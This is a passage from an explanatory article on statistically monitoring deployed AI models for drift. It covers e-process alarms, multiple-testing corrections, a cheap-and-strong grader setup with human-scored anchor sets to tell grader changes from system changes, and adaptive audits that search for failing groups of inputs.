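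She can do slightly better by averaging the scores. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2025) shows that a weighted average of e-processes is more powerful than separate alarm lines with the same weights. If one context's score reaches 400 and the other 19 are near zero, the average still reaches 20, which is enough to raise the alarm, so the average never raises it later than the separate lines do. The average can also raise it earlier, for instance when five contexts have scores of 80. To include the pooled monitor, she adds half its score to half the average of the 20 context scores.

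She can conclude from an average of 20 that something has changed, but not where. Under Hartog and Lei's rule, she can attribute a change to a particular context only if the average is at least 20 in every group of contexts that includes it. A context with a score of 400 always meets this condition, but five contexts with scores of 80 don't if the other 15 scores are near zero, because averaging one of the five with those 15 gives only about 5.

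A dashboard must average the contexts' current scores. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) warns that averaging each context's highest score so far breaks the guarantee, since those peaks may have come at different times.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, offer another way to identify which contexts changed. Their rule adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 20 contexts and a 5% level, it flags r contexts if each has a score of at least 400 / r, so four contexts with scores of 100 would be flagged. Applied to e-processes, the rule limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged contexts to 5%, even if the evaluator chooses when to stop after seeing the scores.

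In one of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, 50 of 100 streams changed at once. Using restarted scores and alarm lines set for a fixed monitoring period, this rule took an average of 77 observations per stream to flag 80% of the changed streams, compared with 112 for a Bonferroni correction. Both gave a false alarm in 3% of trials without a change. Separate charts that ignored the number of streams took only 68 observations, but gave a false alarm in 97% of those trials. They also found that detectors that combine all the streams usually raise an alarm sooner, especially when many streams change, but don't identify which ones changed.

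### A split monitor with two graders

Grading 100 answers a day in 20 contexts costs money, and a company that monitors real traffic may have thousands to grade. *Who Drifted*, a June 2026 paper by Yitao Li, tests a cheaper arrangement in which a cheap language model grades every answer and a stronger model, which costs eight times as much per answer, grades a random sample. The monitor starts from the cheap model's grades and uses the stronger model's grades to correct them, so the stronger model's grades remain the standard.

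Li used 1,498 answers from AI assistants. Each answer belonged to one of six topics and had scores between 0 and 1 on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. For each of the 30 combinations of topic and criterion, the monitor ran a separate e-process to test whether the average score had fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. The total false-alarm allowance was 10%, so an e-process raised an alarm when it reached 30 / 0.1, or 300.

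To simulate a local decline, Li built streams of 1,200 answers. From the 300th answer on, the creative-writing answers came from a pool that the strong grader had marked as unhelpful and the cheap grader had marked as good, so the cheap grades couldn't reveal the problem. For comparison, a second monitor pooled the topics and had one e-process per criterion. The table shows how often each monitor missed the decline in 60 simulated streams.

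| Decline | Share of answers that the strong grader saw | Pooled monitor missed | Split monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| Mild | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 100% | 27% |
| Severe | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 58% | 5% |

The pooled monitor never detected the mild decline. The paper's main text says the split monitor detected it at the same three budgets, but at the lowest budget it did so in only about one stream in 60.

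The monitor's tolerance may explain part of the pooled failure. If creative writing makes up a sixth of the answers and the pooled monitor ignores falls of less than 0.05, helpfulness in creative writing would have to fall by more than 0.3 before the pooled average left the tolerated range. The monitor wouldn't count a smaller fall as a decline, however much data arrived. An evaluator who sets a tolerance for a pooled rate should therefore work out how much worse a single context could get without the pooled fall exceeding that tolerance.

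Li also tried raising the strong grader's share as evidence built up in a topic, which is legitimate because the decision to raise it depends only on past scores. With a starting share of 10%, this method missed 53% of the mild declines at 28% of the cost of using the strong grader on everything. A fixed share of 20% missed 50% at 33% of the cost, so the gain was small. Another rule, which used the strong grader whenever a cheap grade came close to the normal level, caught every mild decline but cost nearly 90% as much as full grading.

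### When the grader changes

All of this assumes that the strong grader stays the same. But it is usually a commercial model behind an API, and its provider can update it too. A company might withdraw a good update to its own model because the grader has become stricter.

Safety checks are especially vulnerable to changes in the grader because violations are rare. If a grader starts mistakenly flagging 2% of harmless answers, the measured violation rate rises from 1% to about 3%, the same rise the evaluator is looking for.

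Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. In the main experiments it had 200 answers. After every fifth new answer, the current strong grader rescored one randomly chosen anchor. The answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from a change in the grader.

A second group of e-processes watches that gap. For a grader score y and a human score h, Li rescales the gap to lie between 0 and 1:

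g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The average of g over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts is the baseline, q. To detect a stricter grader, the e-process multiplies its score by

1 + λ(q − g)

after each rescored anchor, where λ sets how much to stake and depends only on earlier results. Suppose the grader used to agree with the humans on average, so q is 0.5, and now scores every anchor a quarter of a point too low. Then g is 0.375, and with λ at 1 the score grows by a factor of 1.125 each time. There are ten of these e-processes, one for each criterion and direction, so the alarm line is 10 / 0.1, or 100. The score would reach it after 40 rescored anchors, during which 200 new answers would arrive.

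The two alarms then determine a verdict:

- if neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed
- if the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set waiting period after the main alarm, the grader has changed
- if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the waiting period, the system has changed

With a waiting period of 300 answers, a main alarm at answer 700 is attributed to the system only if the anchor alarm has not sounded by answer 1,000. A decline in the system can't affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming an unchanged grader is at most the anchor monitor's false-alarm limit of 10%. The chance of wrongly blaming an unchanged system has no such limit, because a stricter grader also lowers the scores in the main monitor. If the main alarm sounds more than 300 answers before the anchor alarm, the change is wrongly attributed to the system.

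Li tested two real changes of grader. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher marks on most criteria. The anchors flagged this change in all 60 streams, after a median of about 500 answers, and none of the verdicts attributed it to the system. Elsewhere, the paper reports a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The perfect attribution is less impressive than it looks because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a grader that gave higher marks could hardly have set it off.

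The second change was a harder test. Li kept the same model but told it to save the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The verdict was "grader" in 91 of 120 streams with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 110 with a waiting period of 300. In half of the 120 streams the product had also declined, and the rule has no verdict for both changing at once. Li reasonably counts "grader" as correct in those streams, because nobody can trust the main alarm once the grader has changed. But a company that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real decline, so it has to recheck the product with a grader it trusts.

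The monitor performed poorly with small anchor sets. With 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of streams. After a large simulated shift towards strictness, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams where only the grader had changed.

Li compared the anchor monitor with what he describes as standard industry practice, a z-test on recent results rerun after every observation. The z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes. A method related to the CUSUM chart, which Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the more generous grader in only 8% of streams.

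A repeat of the experiments on 1,498 summaries of online posts gave similar results, with some differences in both directions. The anchors caught the switch of model in 50 of 60 streams instead of all 60. They did better on the stricter prompt, with 120 of 120 correct verdicts at the longest waiting period. (The abstract says 240 of 240, but the results table covers 120 streams.)

This is good evidence that anchors can separate the two causes, but it comes from a single author, Li, who assembled the streams from stored scores. Li used real changes of grader but simulated the declines in the product. All the graders were Gemini models, and the scores measured quality, not safety violations. Even on quality, the main monitor detected almost no declines in mathematics answers or in verbosity. The anchor monitor also pools all topics, so it could miss a grader that became unreliable only on answers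 about code, for the same reason that a pooled monitor misses a local decline.

For a safety check, the evaluator would have to choose her anchors differently, deliberately including many violations and borderline cases. In a random sample of 200 answers with a violation rate of 1%, only about two would be violations, and only those two could reveal that the grader had started to overlook harm. She also needs plenty of harmless answers, because a grader that wrongly flags 2% of them would still have a 13% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. Human scores can also become outdated, for example when a company revises its policy, and she would then have to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline.

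### Choosing contexts in advance

Separate monitors work only for contexts that the evaluator has thought to separate. Listing more contexts therefore covers more possible changes, but it slows detection, much more because each context gets fewer prompts than because the correction is stricter. With 200 contexts instead of 20, the stricter correction raises the alarm line from 400 to 4,000, and the wait in an affected context rises from 455 runs to about 630. That increase is tolerable, but each context also gets a tenth as many prompts, so the total across all contexts rises from 9,100 runs to about 126,000.

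Overlapping contexts reduce this problem. In Anthropic's harmful-request test, a monitor for each of the 112 combinations of policy area and language would get less than one of the evaluator's 100 daily prompts on average, and would take nearly two years to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. If she runs 23 monitors, one for each of the 16 areas and one for each of the seven languages, every prompt counts towards two of them. A rise throughout one language takes about a month to detect, and a rise throughout one policy area about two and a half months. The Bonferroni correction remains valid even though the monitors share data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas require only that each monitor's guarantee still holds for someone who can see all the others, which it does here if she draws the prompts at random.

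This design is slow to detect a change in a single combination, such as medical questions in Hindi. If the violation rate triples only there, the rate for Hindi rises to 1.13% and the rate for medical questions to 1.29%, and neither monitor will raise an alarm for a long time. She should give a combination its own monitor if a violation there would do exceptional harm.

Past incidents suggest further ways to divide the data. A useful context groups data that a single change to the system could affect. For example, a filter covers one subject, a routing fault affects one group of servers, and a system prompt applies to one app. OpenAI found the weakness in Codex by evaluating each type of hardware separately, and would not have found it by dividing the data only by topic. If the evaluator records such details with every result, she can add monitors for them later.

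### Searching for a context that isn't on the list

The list will still be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues, whose monitor detected an update to a medical AI scribe, describe a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was designed to catch but misses others, while a broad one covers more changes but detects each more slowly.

Before each new observation, the monitor uses the earlier ones to guess how the data have changed and bets part of its score on that guess. Because it bets first, hindsight can't raise its score on average. In one version, a language model proposes the guesses as yes-or-no questions.

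Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance jumped from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed asking whether a review mentioned the atmosphere, and this version of the monitor detected the change faster than the other realistic monitors. A fixed monitor that used sample sentences about ambiance was slow, even though ambiance was the right subject. On the AI scribe's notes, where the update changed the whole structure of the text, a version that used numerical representations of the text was faster. Averaging the two versions worked well in every test. But the monitor tests for any change in the data, so a change it detects may be harmless.

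A May 2026 paper on adaptive auditing, also by Zhou and colleagues, deals more directly with harm. The auditor looks for a group of inputs on which the system performs below an acceptable level, and may choose each test case after seeing earlier results. Many testers already work this way, but it invalidates ordinary p-values. It also makes the average result meaningless, because the auditor is looking for failures.

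The method tests the claim that the system meets the required accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that a suspect group has an accuracy of 65%. A wrong answer then multiplies the score by 0.35 / 0.15, or 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65 / 0.85, or 0.76. If the claim is true, the score can't grow on average, whichever groups the auditor picks. A score of 20 is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that a failing group exists. The auditor can switch groups at any time without correcting for the number tried, because every bet multiplies the same score.

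Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts information about patients' social needs from clinical notes. Its answers matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 of them fell below the required 83%. The automated auditor had no accuracy figures for the categories, but it learned to predict failures from the text and sampled the less accurate categories more often (the correlation between sampling and accuracy was −0.84).

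In a second experiment, with simulated weaknesses in chemistry, an auditor who already knew the weak area could finish in 15 to 25 cases. Rare violations would take far longer. If the acceptable violation rate is 1%, the auditor needs about seven runs in an unlisted context with a 20% rate, but about 230 in one with a 3% rate. Both counts start after she has found the context.

Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues use a second e-process to test the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has examined that many cases. Even then, a pass only means that this auditor's search did not find a failing group. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. A pass would show that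 the whole system is sound only if the strategy were certain to find any failing group eventually, and only in the limit of a very long search.

The number of cases and the minimum group size both need care in safety work. The paper suggests that the number of cases could match the number of attempts a typical user makes, with more for high-risk uses. Someone trying to get help with a weapon will make far more attempts than that. The minimum group size is a problem because questions about nerve agents make up much less than 5% of ordinary traffic. The auditor can instead search within a collection of dangerous requests, where 5% is a much smaller share of real use.

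An audit also compares performance with a fixed standard, not with last month's performance. If it finds a context at 3%, that context may have been at 3% all along, so the evaluator has to run the same prompts on an older version of the model, if one is still available, before calling the result drift.

Either way, she should add the context to her regular monitoring. The new monitor has to start from fresh runs, because the auditor picked the earlier ones for their failures. It also needs a share of the false-alarm allowance, and she can't take this share from monitors already running without raising their alarm lines. It is easier to reserve some of the allowance from the start. If she reserves one percentage point of the original five, she can give half a point to the first context she discovers, a quarter to the second, and so on, and the total will never exceed 5%. The monitor for the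 first discovered context would have an alarm line of 200 and would take about 400 runs to detect a rise from 1% to 3%.
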